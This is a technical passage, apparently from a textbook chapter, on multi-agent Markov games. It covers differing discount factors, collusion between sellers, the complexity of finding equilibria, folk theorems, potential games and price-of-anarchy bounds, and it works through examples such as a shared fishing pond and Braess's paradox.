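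A single problem may call for more than one of these measures. Mertens and colleagues describe three workers who divide three toxic tasks among themselves every day. The worst task exposes the most skilled worker to an average dose of 17.5, and the other two to 28 and 56. Harm from one day's dose reaches half its maximum at 25, so daily harm alone favours always giving this task to the most skilled worker. Over thirty days, though, that worker would receive 525, and harm from a month's dose reaches half its maximum at 400. Daily harm is easy to include because it is another reward at each step. Monthly harm requires running totals. Kim and colleagues' method can combine running totals with an aggregate of averages, which partly provides what Mertens and colleagues ask for.

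### Agents with different discount factors

Even a plain sum stops being an ordinary MDP when the agents discount differently. Suppose agent 1 has a discount factor of 0.9 and agent 2 has 0.5. The sum of their utilities is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \big(0.9^t\, r_{1,t} + 0.5^t\, r_{2,t}\big)\Big].$$

The weight on agent 1's reward, relative to agent 2's, is $(0.9/0.5)^t = 1.8^t$, which reaches 18.9 after five steps. A reward that depends only on the state and the joint action, with one discount factor, keeps the relative weight constant, so it cannot represent this sum.

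Pitis gives an example with a single state and two objectives, which could also be two agents. Each day the decision-maker either works or plays. Work yields 0.3, discounted at 0.9, and play yields 0.5, discounted at 0.5. Working for ever is worth 3.00 and playing for ever 1.00. The best plan is to play once and then work for ever, which is worth 3.20.

A stationary policy cannot play today and work from tomorrow, because the state is the same every day. A decision-maker who added up the two values afresh each morning would choose that plan each time and so play for ever, which is the worst of these plans.

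Pitis proves that this problem is general. If the agents' discount factors may differ, no aggregate that depends only on the current state can meet three conditions at once: the agents and the operator satisfy Harsanyi's premises, every agent counts for something, and the operator's preferences today about tomorrow's actions match those it will have tomorrow. Harsanyi's theorem requires fixed weights, and fixed weights are consistent over time only if every agent has the same discount factor as the operator.

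Economists have found the same conflict in decisions about shared consumption. Jackson and Yariv showed in *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2015) that if people differ at all in their time preferences, every efficient way of combining their utilities is inconsistent over time, unless one person dictates the choice. This happens because the group reapplies the same weights at each date.

Pitis avoids this by letting the weights change, which adds one number per agent to the state. At every step the operator multiplies each agent's weight by that agent's discount factor and divides it by the operator's own. If the operator discounts at 0.9, the weight on work stays at 1 and the weight on play falls to $0.5/0.9 = 0.56$ after a day. Play is then worth 0.28, less than the 0.3 from work, so the operator chooses play once and work from then on.

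This makes the plan consistent, but every later choice then depends on the first day's weights, and in the long run the plan follows the most patient agent's preferences. That is hard to justify if the later steps involve other people, or people whose wishes have changed. Pitis suggests gradually replacing the old weights with current ones. In one calculation, the decision-maker slowly comes to value an occasional day of play. When the old weights fade by 5% a step, the best plan is to play once, work for 23 days and then play every tenth day. By the first day's standards this is worth 3.163, against 3.200 for a plan that never adapts.

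### Who is left out of the sum

Whom the operator includes in the total can matter more than which formula it uses. Suppose two sellers make the same product at a cost of 20 a unit, and buyers take $100 - p$ units at a price $p$. If the sellers compete, each can win the whole market by charging slightly less than the other, so the price falls to 20. An operator that maximises the sellers' joint profit charges 60.

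| Price | Units sold | Sellers' profit | Buyers' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 0 | 3,200 | 3,200 |
| 60 | 40 | 1,600 | 800 | 2,400 |

The buyers' gain is what they were willing to pay minus what they paid. The operator finds the plan that is best for the sellers, which brings them 1,600 but costs the buyers 2,400. An operator that also counted the buyers would charge 20. So central control can be worse than competition for everyone together if the operator's total includes only some of them.

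Sellers may reach the higher price without an operator. Suppose each seller sees both of last period's prices, so that these are part of the state, and follows the rule "charge 60 if we both charged 60 last time, otherwise charge 20". A seller who keeps to the rule earns 800 a period, a discounted total of 8,000 at a discount factor of 0.9. A seller who undercuts earns nearly 1,600 once and then nothing. The rule is therefore a stationary equilibrium whenever the discount factor is at least 1/2. A similar rule based on past behaviour could protect the fish in the pond, but here the agents' restraint harms people outside the game.

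A learning program that only tries to raise its own profit could learn such a rule. Sadoune, Joanis and Lodi (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion and the Minimum Price Markov Game*, cite studies of markets with a few sellers in which simple learning algorithms came to collude without direct interaction. They then simulated public procurement, where the lowest bid wins the contract. Each firm bid either a fair price or a higher one, and the higher price paid off only if every firm chose it. They used several learning methods, training each firm on its own profit.

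Under the lowest-bid rule, the firms generally did not settle on the high price. When they did coordinate, the coordination depended heavily on self-reinforcing trends. The test offers some reassurance about tenders of this kind, but less about online shops, because its firms had only two possible bids and all knew the value of the contract. Sadoune and colleagues also warn that accidental collusion of this sort would not trigger antitrust law, because each program pursues its own profit and it is hard to prove that anyone intended them to coordinate.

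## Finding the equilibria when each agent has its own utility

When the other agents' policies are stationary, an agent can find its best response by solving an ordinary MDP. A computer can therefore check a proposed stationary equilibrium quickly by solving one MDP per agent and testing whether any agent could gain by changing its policy. Finding an equilibrium is harder because each agent's MDP depends on the policies of all the others.

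One way to look for an equilibrium is to let the agents take turns switching to a best response. In the pond, starting from joint restraint, this stops after two switches, with both agents overfishing. In some other games it never stops, because one agent's improvement can lower the other agents' utilities, and a series of improvements can lead back to the start. A single operator can't cycle this way because each improvement to its plan raises the total.

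### A game in which the agents have to randomise

Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman give a small example in *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games*. Agent 1 chooses in state 1 and agent 2 chooses in state 2. "Keep" leaves the state unchanged and "send" switches to the other state. The discount factor is 0.75.

| State | Who chooses | Rewards after "keep" | Rewards after "send" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent 1 | Agent 1 gets 1, agent 2 gets 0 | Agent 1 gets 0, agent 2 gets 3 |
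| 2 | Agent 2 | Agent 1 gets 3, agent 2 gets 1 | Both get 0 |

Agent 2 does best to match agent 1, sending if agent 1 sends and keeping if agent 1 keeps. Agent 1 does best to do the opposite of agent 2. One agent can therefore always do better by switching, so no pair of deterministic stationary policies is an equilibrium.

The only stationary equilibrium is random. Agent 1 will randomise only if keeping and sending are worth the same to it. Keeping for ever is worth $1/(1-0.75) = 4$, so sending must also be worth 4, and state 2 must be worth $4/0.75 = 5.33$ to agent 1. If agent 2 sends with probability $q$, the value of state 2 to agent 1 is

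$$(1-q)(3 + 0.75 \times 5.33) + q\,(0.75 \times 4) = 7 - 4q,$$

which equals 5.33 when $q = 5/12$. The same calculation for agent 2 shows that agent 1 has to send with probability 2/3. Each agent's odds are set by what makes the other agent indifferent. Nobody is bluffing, since both agents see the state and only one of them chooses at a time.

Starting from state 1, agent 1 gets 4 and agent 2 gets 5.33 in this equilibrium. An operator would have agent 1 send and agent 2 keep, which gives them 9 and 6. Both would be better off, but agent 2 could then raise its utility to 6.86 by sending.

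### Putting an equilibrium into the Bellman equation

Shapley's method for two agents with opposed interests is a small change to value iteration. In each state, the operator's maximum over actions becomes the value of a one-step zero-sum game, the most that agent 1 can guarantee itself by randomising:

$$V(s) = \operatorname*{val}_{a_1,a_2}\Big[ R_1(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \Big]$$

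If every entry of a zero-sum game changes by at most $d$, the game's value changes by at most $d$. Each sweep therefore multiplies the error by at most $\gamma$, as it does with a single operator, so the sweeps converge to the equilibrium.

For general-sum games, the natural next step is to compute a Nash equilibrium of the one-step game in each state and use each agent's payoff there as its new value. A Nash equilibrium gives each agent an action, or probabilities over actions, such that no agent gains by switching alone. *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Hu and Wellman, 2003) builds a learning algorithm on this idea and proves that it converges if the one-step games encountered during learning satisfy strict conditions. In tests on two grid games that violate these conditions, the algorithm always converged in the game with one set of equilibrium values and sometimes failed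 to converge in the game with three.

A unique equilibrium does not guarantee that the sweeps converge either, as the keep-or-send game shows. Starting from values of 0, the sweeps settle into an endless cycle of five pairs of choices: both agents keep, both keep again, only agent 1 sends, both send, only agent 2 sends. The cycle arises because, when keeping and sending are worth almost the same to agent 1, a tiny change in its values flips its choice, which abruptly changes the value of state 1 to agent 2. In the fish war, by contrast, the agents' choices with many seasons left approached the stationary equilibrium.

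Zinkevich and colleagues also proved that the action values these algorithms store are not enough to recover the equilibrium. Suppose agent 1's reward for sending rises from 0 to 0.25, and its reward when agent 2 keeps rises from 3 to 3.25. Both agents' action values are the same in the new equilibrium as in the old one, but agent 2 now sends with probability 1/2 instead of 5/12, so an algorithm that uses only the action values cannot distinguish the two games.

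If the agents play the five pairs in the cycle over and over in reverse order, neither can gain by deviating at any point. Zinkevich and colleagues call this a cyclic equilibrium. In thousands of randomly generated games where the agents took turns, value iteration found a cycle of at most 100 steps, or a stationary policy, in 99.99% of cases. When the agents chose simultaneously, in 26% of the largest games none of the update rules tested reached a stationary equilibrium. One of the same rules found a cyclic equilibrium about 99% of the time.

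### Existence, and more than one equilibrium

Fink and Takahashi proved in 1964 that every game with finitely many agents, states and actions has a stationary equilibrium if the agents may randomise. Proofs of this kind use a fixed-point theorem. One such proof defines a rule that takes any list of the agents' policies and smoothly shifts each agent's odds towards actions that would serve it better. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that the rule leaves at least one list unchanged, and in that list no agent can gain by changing its policy. Unlike Shapley's argument, this proof gives no reason to expect that applying the rule repeatedly will lead to such a list.

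Nor does it rule out several equilibria. Take the version of the pond that needs two steps to refill, with $\gamma$ still at 0.9. It has three stationary equilibria:

| What each agent does in a full pond | Each agent's utility | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Restrains itself | 20 | 40 |
| Overfishes 83% of the time | 11.70 | 23.39 |
| Overfishes | 11.07 | 22.14 |

Predicting that the agents will play an equilibrium is therefore a weak forecast for this pond, since the best equilibrium's total is nearly twice the worst's. The outcome depends on what the agents expect of each other. An agent does best to restrain itself as long as the other overfishes less than 83% of the time, so two agents that start by choosing at random would drift towards restraint. In the penalty game with actions A, B and C, the same kind of drift led the agents away from the best equilibrium.

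### How hard an equilibrium is to compute

Computer scientists use a class of problems called PPAD to classify the search for equilibria. Every problem in PPAD has a solution that a computer can check quickly, but the proof that one exists gives no quick way to find it. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for the hardest problems in the class, the PPAD-complete ones, and most theorists expect none exists.

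Finding a Nash equilibrium is already PPAD-complete for two agents in a game with one state and one step. *The Complexity of Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford, 2022) proves that finding a stationary equilibrium of a discounted Markov game is also in PPAD, so in this sense adding states does not make the problem harder. The paper also proves that the problem remains PPAD-hard when only one agent chooses in each state, although some restrictions on the rewards make those games solvable in polynomial time.

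In one-step games, correlated and coarse correlated equilibria are easier to find than Nash equilibria. In both, a referee draws a joint action at random and tells each agent its part, as traffic lights do. In a correlated equilibrium, no agent gains by disobeying after it hears its instruction. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, each agent must decide whether to follow the referee before hearing its instruction, and no agent gains by opting out and playing a fixed action instead.

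Rock, paper, scissors shows how much weaker a coarse correlated equilibrium is than a correlated equilibrium. Suppose the referee picks one of the three throws at random and gives both players the same one, so every round is a tie. A player who opts out and always plays the same throw wins, loses and ties equally often. Opting out therefore gains nothing, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because a player who is told "rock" knows that the opponent was told the same and would do better by playing paper.

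Correlated and coarse correlated equilibria are easy to compute in one-step games because the unknowns are the probabilities of the joint actions, and each condition that no agent gains by deviating is a linear inequality in them. In a Nash equilibrium the agents randomise separately, so the unknowns are each agent's own action probabilities, and the conditions contain products of them.

Finding a stationary equilibrium of a Markov game remains PPAD-hard under the same relaxation. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022) proved this in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* for coarse correlated equilibria, even approximate ones, with two agents and a discount factor of 1/2. Their proof uses games in which the agents take turns. Only one agent has a choice in each state, so a referee has nothing to coordinate, and every coarse correlated equilibrium amounts to a Nash equilibrium.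 They then build a circuit from these states, using the probability of an action in a state as the signal on a wire, so that any equilibrium of the game solves the circuit.

This left open whether the difficulty came only from taking turns. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) showed that it does not, because the problem stays PPAD-complete when one agent controls every transition and the other affects only the rewards. In these games a referee can coordinate the agents, and the equilibria need not amount to Nash equilibria. The problem becomes easy again if the referee may draw one random number at the start and use it to pick a list of stationary policies, so the difficulty comes from requiring a fresh draw from the same distribution at every visit to a state.

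### Equilibria that change with time

Coarse correlated equilibria are easy to compute if policies need not be stationary. The algorithm cuts the game off after enough steps that the rest hardly matters. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the steps after step 44 contribute less than 1% of the value of a constant reward. The algorithm then solves the last step as a one-step game, uses the resulting values to solve the step before, and works back to the start. This is value iteration again, except that the agents keep the policy from every sweep instead of only the last, much as in a cyclic equilibrium.

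This does not help with Nash equilibria, because each step of the calculation would still be PPAD-hard. *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* (2026) proves that computing a demanding form of correlated equilibrium is also hard, even in a two-step game, if the referee draws its recommendations separately for each state and step.

If the agents do not know the transitions and rewards, they have to learn by playing. Estimating the result of every joint action is impractical even for ten agents with five actions each. In Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang's algorithm, each agent instead runs its own learning rule in each state, using only its own actions and rewards. The rule is "no-regret", meaning that over many rounds the agent's average reward comes close to that of the best single action in hindsight, whatever the other agents do. When every agent has almost no regret, none would have done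 much better by always playing one fixed action. This is the definition of an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium, so the record of what the agents played can serve as the referee's lottery.

The upper bound on the number of games the agents need to play grows with the largest number of actions that any one agent has, 5 in the example, instead of with the number of joint actions. The bound is still impractically large because it includes a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^{10}$, which is ten billion for a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9.

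Work in 2025 and 2026 has refined the picture:

- *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes an algorithm whose cost depends on the sum of the agents' action counts, 50 in the example. The cost is the lowest possible for two agents with opposed interests. Whether it is for general-sum games remains open.
- *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends such guarantees to agents that want to be safe against errors in the model of the environment.
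- *Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games* (2025) gives a training method under which the most any agent could gain by deviating shrinks as $\log T / T$ over $T$ rounds, so doubling the rounds almost halves it.
- Mu, Chen and Jia (2026), in *Exploiting Aggregate Feedback for Decentralized Equilibrium Learning in Markov Games*, let each agent observe a total, such as a town's electricity demand. From the total, an agent can work out what each of its other actions would have earned at that step. In their simulated power grid, this left agents with less to gain by deviating than earlier methods did. In the worst case the guaranteed cost is of the same order as before.

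### When everyone learns at once

Each agent's MDP keeps changing while the others learn, so its estimates go out of date. A common remedy is to let some quantities change much more slowly than others. Mu and colleagues update policies at every visit to a state but update the values only after a batch of visits. Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich (2021), in *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, let one of two agents with opposed interests learn much more slowly than the other. The fast learner then faces an almost fixed opponent and stays close to a best response, and both policies converge to the equilibrium. *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games* (2026) proves convergence to an approximate equilibrium for agents that have opposed or identical interests and learn only from their own payoffs.

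Hart and Mas-Colell proved in 2003 that if each agent's learning rule ignores the other agents' payoffs, no rule can guarantee convergence to a Nash equilibrium in every game. This condition is realistic because agents with separate utilities seldom know each other's rewards.

### Threats

An agent's policy can also depend on what happened earlier, which allows threats. In the original pond, where the only stationary equilibrium is joint overfishing, suppose both agents fish with restraint until someone overfishes, and then both overfish forever. An agent that breaks this agreement gets 3 immediately. The pond is then equally likely to be full, which is worth 15.79 under permanent overfishing, or empty, which is worth 14.21. Its expected value is 15, or 13.5 after discounting, so breaking the agreement yields 16.5, compared with 20 for keeping it.

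The threat of permanent overfishing is credible because joint overfishing is an equilibrium, in which neither agent gains by stopping alone. The threat deters overfishing if $\gamma$ is at least 2/3. An operator prefers restraint whenever $\gamma$ is above 1/2, but no threat can enforce it when $\gamma$ is below 2/3, because permanent overfishing is the harshest punishment one agent can inflict on the other.

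At $\gamma = 0.9$ a much milder threat is enough. If the agents respond to a violation by overfishing the next full pond once and then returning to restraint, breaking the agreement yields 19.42, still less than 20. The agents also do not need to observe each other's actions. Since joint restraint never empties the pond, an empty pond proves that someone overfished. In that case, an agent that overfishes once goes undetected half the time, but its utility is still only 18.39. If droughts could also empty the pond, the agents would sometimes punish each other when no one had overfished, and short punishments would reduce their utility less than permanent ones.

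The general result is the folk theorem. If the agents are patient enough, every achievable set of utilities that gives each agent more than its minimax is the result of some equilibrium. An agent's minimax is the lowest utility the others can hold it to when it responds as well as it can. *A Folk Theorem for Stochastic Games* (Dutta, 1995) extended the theorem from repeated games to games with changing states.

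Fudenberg and Yamamoto (2009), in *The Folk Theorem for Irreducible Stochastic Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring*, explain the main condition, which is that no agent can stop the game from moving between any two states. Today's state then hardly matters in the distant future. The pond qualifies, because either agent can empty it sometimes and it always refills. A lake whose fish can die out does not qualify, because one act may permanently change what is possible, and a threat about later seasons means little if there will be no fish. Fudenberg and Yamamoto also prove a version for agents that see only a noisy public signal of each other's actions, provided that the agents can tell from it, over time, whose behaviour changed.

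An agent that makes decisions daily instead of yearly discounts very little between decisions, but this is different from being patient, because the fish grow back no faster. Pęski and Wiseman (2015), in *A folk theorem for stochastic games with infrequent state changes*, study this case, in which periods get shorter while the discount rate and the speed of the environment stay fixed. A folk theorem still holds, but it needs a different definition of which utilities are achievable.

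The folk theorem implies that threats can make the operator's plan an equilibrium, but not that the agents will choose it. In the pond, very patient agents each average 2 per step if both restrain themselves, and each can hold the other to 1.5. Joint restraint is then an equilibrium outcome, but so are joint overfishing and an unequal deal that gives one agent close to 2 and the other about 1.6.

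Carrying out a threat also hurts the agent that made it. After a breach, both agents would rather return to 20 each than accept 15.79. If they expect to renegotiate, the threat no longer deters a breach. Cave, who showed that threats can make all the players of the fish war better off, proposed a definition of equilibrium that rules out such renegotiation, and found that repeated or severe breaches limit how much cooperation threats can support.

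### Markov potential games

In some games the agents behave as if they were maximising one quantity after all. A Markov potential game has a function $\Phi$ of the agents' policies, the potential, such that whenever one agent changes its policy, its utility changes by exactly as much as $\Phi$ does:

$$\Phi_s(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - \Phi_s(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) = V_i^{\pi_i',\,\pi_{-i}}(s) - V_i^{\pi_i,\,\pi_{-i}}(s)$$

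Equivalently, each agent's utility is $\Phi$ plus a term that depends only on what the others do. Improvements can no longer cycle, because each one raises $\Phi$. *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman and colleagues, 2021) proves that such games always have a deterministic stationary equilibrium. If every agent repeatedly adjusts its policy in the direction that raises its own utility, the group gets within $\varepsilon$ of an equilibrium after a number of rounds proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$. If the agents have to estimate that direction from experience, the bound is proportional to $1/\varepsilon^6$.

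It is not enough for the one-step game in every state to have a potential. The pond shows why. An agent's reward in a full pond depends only on its own action, so the sum of the two rewards is a potential for that state, and an empty pond offers no choices that matter. Now start from joint restraint and change one policy at a time until both agents are back where they began:

| Change | Effect on the utility of the agent that changes |
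|---|---|
| Agent 1 starts to overfish every time | +0.69 |
| Agent 2 starts to overfish half the time | +1.13 |
| Agent 1 returns to restraint | −1.58 |
| Agent 2 returns to restraint | −0.41 |

The changes add up to −0.17, so a potential would have to be 0.17 lower at the end than at the start. The policies are the same at both points, so no potential exists. The problem comes from the transitions, not the rewards. Each agent's action changes the probability of an empty pond, and how much an agent loses from an empty pond depends on how both of them fish. Leonardos and colleagues show that a potential in every state guarantees one for the whole game if the agents' actions do not affect the transitions, or if the rewards in different states are related in certain ways. A game can also have a potential overall even if the agents have directly opposed interests in some states.

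The pond does have a looser, "ordinal" potential, which only has to rise whenever a change of policy raises the utility of the agent making it. One such potential is the sum of the two agents' probabilities of overfishing. Leonardos and colleagues' method still converges in such games in the long run, but here it converges to joint overfishing, so agents can raise a potential together while their total utility falls.

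### Selecting the best equilibrium with one-bit signals

*Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback* (Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin, 2026) presents a method that steers agents to the equilibrium with the highest total utility, or the highest value of another aggregate such as the product of utilities. The agents see the state and their own rewards, but not each other's actions or rewards.

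Learning proceeds in phases. At the start of a phase, each agent picks one of its deterministic stationary policies at random, and it follows that policy, with occasional random actions, until the phase ends. From what it observed, it estimates its own utility $U_i$ and the utility of its best response. It then sends everyone a single bit, "content" or "discontent". An agent that could gain more than a set tolerance by switching always signals discontent. Otherwise, when the aim is the plain sum, it signals content with probability

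$$\xi^{\,C_i - U_i},$$

where $\xi$ is a number between 0 and 1 that all the agents share and $C_i$ is at least as large as any utility the agent could get. The agents draw their signals independently, so the probability that all of them signal content is the product of these terms, $\xi^{\sum_i C_i - \sum_i U_i}$. The exponent contains the total, although no agent ever learns it. Each agent counts how often each of its own policies was part of a unanimous "content", and finally commits to the policy with the highest count.

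In the slow-refilling pond, take $\xi = 0.9$ and $C_i = 20$, and ignore the occasional random actions. When both agents restrain themselves, both always signal content. When both overfish, each signals content 39% of the time, and both do so 15% of the time. When only one overfishes, each would gain by switching, so both signal discontent. Each of the four combinations comes up in about a quarter of the phases. After 100 phases, both agents have signalled content together about 25 times under restraint and about 4 times under overfishing, and both commit to restraint.

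In the original pond, only joint overfishing passes the test when the tolerance is zero. An agent that permanently leaves joint restraint gains 0.69, so with a tolerance of 0.7 joint restraint also passes, and the method selects it because its total is higher. With a large enough tolerance, every joint policy would pass, and the method would then look for the operator's best plan.

Kiremitci and colleagues prove that the expected cumulative shortfall from the best equilibrium grows only logarithmically with time, apart from a loss caused by the random actions. Their proof assumes that some deterministic policies pass the test and that exactly one of them is best. The first assumption fails in the keep-or-send game if the tolerance is too small.

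The hardness results still apply to this method, because the agents find good policies by chance. An agent with five actions in each of ten states has nearly ten million deterministic policies, so two such agents have about $10^{14}$ pairs, and the number of phases that the proof requires grows at least with the square of the number of pairs. The method also relies on every agent to follow the signalling rule. Kiremitci and colleagues point out that an agent that uses a smaller $\xi$ than the others gives its own utility more weight in the choice of equilibrium. An agent could also signal discontent just to block an equilibrium it dislikes. The method therefore suits agents whose learning programs come from one designer better than it suits rivals who write their own.

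## Measuring what separate utilities cost

The operator's plan for the pond is worth 40 in total, and the only stationary equilibrium is worth 31.58. The price of anarchy is the best achievable total utility divided by the total utility of the worst equilibrium, which for the pond is 40/31.58 = 1.27. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou introduced the idea in 1999 as the "coordination ratio". The price of stability uses the best equilibrium instead of the worst. If it is above 1, no equilibrium matches the operator's total, so helping the agents settle on a better equilibrium cannot close the whole gap.

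For costs such as travel time, the equilibrium's cost is the numerator, so a higher ratio still means a larger loss. Some papers also put the equilibrium in the numerator for utilities, so their ratios are the inverse of those given here.

### What the ratios depend on

The price of anarchy is hard to interpret without knowing which policies the agents may use. If the pond's agents may use only stationary policies, there is one equilibrium, so the price of anarchy and the price of stability are both 1.27. If they may also threaten to punish overfishing, joint restraint becomes an equilibrium and the price of stability falls to 1. The price of anarchy stays at 1.27 because no punishment is harsher than joint overfishing.

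The pond's price of anarchy over stationary policies also depends on the discount factor $\gamma$. When $\gamma$ is above 1/2, it is $2(1+\gamma)/3$, which approaches 4/3 as $\gamma$ approaches 1. When $\gamma$ is below 1/2, it is 1 because the operator overfishes too, so a ratio of 1 does not mean that the fish are conserved.

If the pond takes two steps to refill, joint restraint and joint overfishing are both stationary equilibria. The price of stability is 1 and the price of anarchy is 40/22.14 = 1.81. An adviser who could get the agents to expect restraint from each other would help in this case, but not in the original pond if the agents could not make threats.

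Carmona's *Nash Equilibrium to Social Optimum and Back* adds a "price of instability", the most that one agent can gain by leaving the operator's plan while everyone else keeps to it. In the pond it is 20.69 − 20 = 0.69. Computing it takes only the operator's plan and one best response, so it is a quick first test. If it is zero, the plan is an equilibrium and the price of stability is 1, but the price of anarchy can still be high, as in the slow-refilling pond.

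### Braess's paradox

Suppose 4,000 cars drive from a start to a destination by one of two routes. Each route has a narrow road, which takes 1 minute for every 100 cars on it, and a wide road, which always takes 40 minutes. The narrow road comes first on one route and last on the other. The drivers split evenly, and each trip takes 20 + 40 = 60 minutes.

Now the city opens a link that takes practically no time to cross and lets drivers use both narrow roads. A narrow road is faster than a wide one whenever fewer than 4,000 cars use it, so every driver prefers it. All 4,000 end up on both narrow roads and take 40 + 40 = 80 minutes, a third longer than before the link opened. No driver can do better by switching back to a wide road, because it also takes 40 minutes.

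An operator who routed all the cars would ignore the link and keep the average at 60. A new option cannot hurt an operator, who can still choose the best old plan, but it can hurt separate agents. Removing an option can also help them, as in the pond, where a barrier that made overfishing impossible would raise each agent's utility from 15.79 to 20.

The price of anarchy here rises from 1 to 80/60 = 4/3, the same as on Pigou's two roads. Roughgarden and Tardos proved that it cannot exceed 4/3 on any road network where travel times grow linearly with traffic and each driver is a negligible share of that traffic.

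### How to prove a bound

A result of that kind holds for every equilibrium of a class of games, and proving it doesn't require finding any of them. The usual proof method is the smoothness argument. Let $W$ be the agents' total utility, $a$ an equilibrium of a one-step game, and $a^*$ a joint action that maximises $W$.

1. No agent gains by switching alone from $a$ to its part of $a^*$. Adding this up over the agents gives $W(a) \ge \sum_i u_i(a_i^*, a_{-i})$, where $u_i$ is agent $i$'s utility.
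2. Suppose that the game is smooth, meaning that for some fixed numbers $\lambda > 0$ and $\mu \ge 0$, every pair of joint actions satisfies $\sum_i u_i(a_i^*, a_{-i}) \ge \lambda W(a^*) - \mu W(a)$.
3. Together these give $(1+\mu)\,W(a) \ge \lambda W(a^*)$, so the price of anarchy is at most $(1+\mu)/\lambda$.

All the difficulty is in the second step. It requires that the utilities agents would get by each switching alone to their part of the best plan add up to a good share of the best total, unless the current total is already high.

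The argument requires only that no agent would gain by switching to a fixed action, which is the condition for a coarse correlated equilibrium. The bound therefore also applies to the average play of no-regret learners, as Garrido-Merchán emphasises.

In the following search problem, two robots can settle on half the best total, the worst outcome a bound of 2 allows. Sites X and Y each hold a treasure worth 1, and site Z is empty. Robot 1 can go to X or Y, and robot 2 to X or Z. A treasure counts once however many robots find it, so the best total is 2, with robot 1 at Y and robot 2 at X. Each robot's reward is its marginal contribution, the amount by which the total would fall without it. If robot 1 goes to X and robot 2 to Z, the total is 1, but neither gains by switching alone. Robot 1 would still earn 1 at Y, and robot 2 would still earn 0 at X.

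### Bounds for Markov games

*Markov Games with Decoupled Dynamics* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extends the argument to games with many steps. Each agent has its own state, such as a robot's position, which only that agent's actions can change, and its policy depends only on that state. Rewards may still depend on everyone's states and actions. The smoothness inequality has to hold at each step.

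Suppose robot 1 switches from an equilibrium to its part of the best plan. It now moves as it would under the best plan, and the others move as before, because robot 1 cannot affect their positions. At each step, the situation is the same as if robot 1 came from a run of the best plan and the others from a separate run of the equilibrium. The single-step inequality holds for every such mixture, and summing it over the steps gives the same bound, $(1+\mu)/\lambda$.

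This reasoning fails in the pond because one agent's overfishing empties it for both. If a full pond is treated as a one-step game, joint overfishing is the equilibrium and also gives the highest immediate total, 6, so the price of anarchy is 1. Over the whole game, it rises to 1.27.

Even when agents cannot affect each other's states, a low price of anarchy at every step does not guarantee a low one overall. In a counterexample by Zhang and colleagues, two agents each choose route A or B once, and both then receive the same reward at each of two later steps. The first reward is 2 if they are on the same route and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 for each agent on B. Taken separately, the two steps have prices of anarchy of 2 and 1. Over the whole game, both choosing B gives 4, but an equilibrium in which each chooses A with probability 3/4 gives 1.75 on average, a ratio of 2.29. Smoothness rules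 this out because its inequality must hold for all joint actions, not only equilibria.

For games in which agents move around a grid to cover treasure, Zhang and colleagues derive a bound of 2, both when each agent receives its marginal contribution and when each receives the total. The bound falls to 1.58 under a sharing rule that gives a lone agent the treasure's full value, two agents 42% each, and three agents 25% each. In the example with sites X, Y and Z, robot 2 would gain 0.42 under this rule by joining robot 1 at X. Robot 1 would then do better at Y, and the robots would reach the best total.

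In a simulation with three agents on a 7 × 7 grid, training on each of the three reward rules gave a total of about 50, while the best total was about 70. The ratio of 1.4 is within both bounds, but it covers only the equilibria that training reached, and the worst equilibria may have lower totals.

A related guarantee comes from Kumar, Varakantham and Kumar (2017), in *Decentralized Planning in Stochastic Environments with Submodular Rewards*. They prove that every Nash equilibrium reaches at least half the best total if three conditions hold:

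- No agent's actions affect another agent's state.
- An extra agent never lowers the total reward, and it adds no more to a larger group than to a smaller one. (Mathematicians call such a total monotone and submodular.)
- Each agent's own reward is at least its marginal contribution.

Patrols guarding a target are a typical case. If each patrol independently stops an attacker half the time, one patrol stops 1/2 of attacks, two stop 3/4 and three stop 7/8. Two patrols that split the credit equally get 3/8 each, which is more than the 1/4 that the second one adds. The proof uses induction on the number of steps to show that long-run totals inherit the last two properties from the rewards. It then applies Vetta's 2002 theorem about one-step games.

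A fishery violates the first two conditions. One boat's catch changes the stock for all the others, and an extra boat can lower the long-run total, as it does in the fish war.

Without conditions like these, there may be no bound. *Social Welfare in Battery Charging Games* gives a multi-step example in which the best plan has positive value and the worst equilibrium has zero value, so the price of anarchy is infinite. It remains infinite even if small groups can change their plans together. In a game with $T$ steps, it becomes finite only when groups of $T-1$ agents can do so, and it is then at most $T$ if prices rise over time. *Approximating Optimal Policies in Heterogeneous Asynchronous Multi-player Bandits* (2026), which studies players who choose among options with different average payouts, finds that even the price of stability is unbounded in general. Both ratios are low when the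 payouts are similar.

### Very large populations

With enough agents, each one has a negligible effect on the others, but the effects still add up. *On the (in)efficiency of MFG equilibria* (Cardaliaguet and Rainer, 2018) studies mean-field games in which infinitely many identical agents control their own positions. Each agent has a cost for moving and a cost that depends on its own position and the other agents' positions.

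An equilibrium matches the planner's cost from every starting distribution only if the harm an agent does to the others is the same wherever it goes. Its choice of position then makes no difference to them, so nothing is lost when it ignores them. Cardaliaguet and Rainer show that common cost functions rarely meet this condition. For example, if every agent has the same congestion cost regardless of position, the equilibrium is efficient only if that cost doesn't depend on how the agents are distributed. Otherwise the agents could lower it by moving together, but none has a reason to move alone.

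The agents' costs meet the condition if each agent's cost is the harm it suffers plus the harm it causes, minus the average harm caused per agent.

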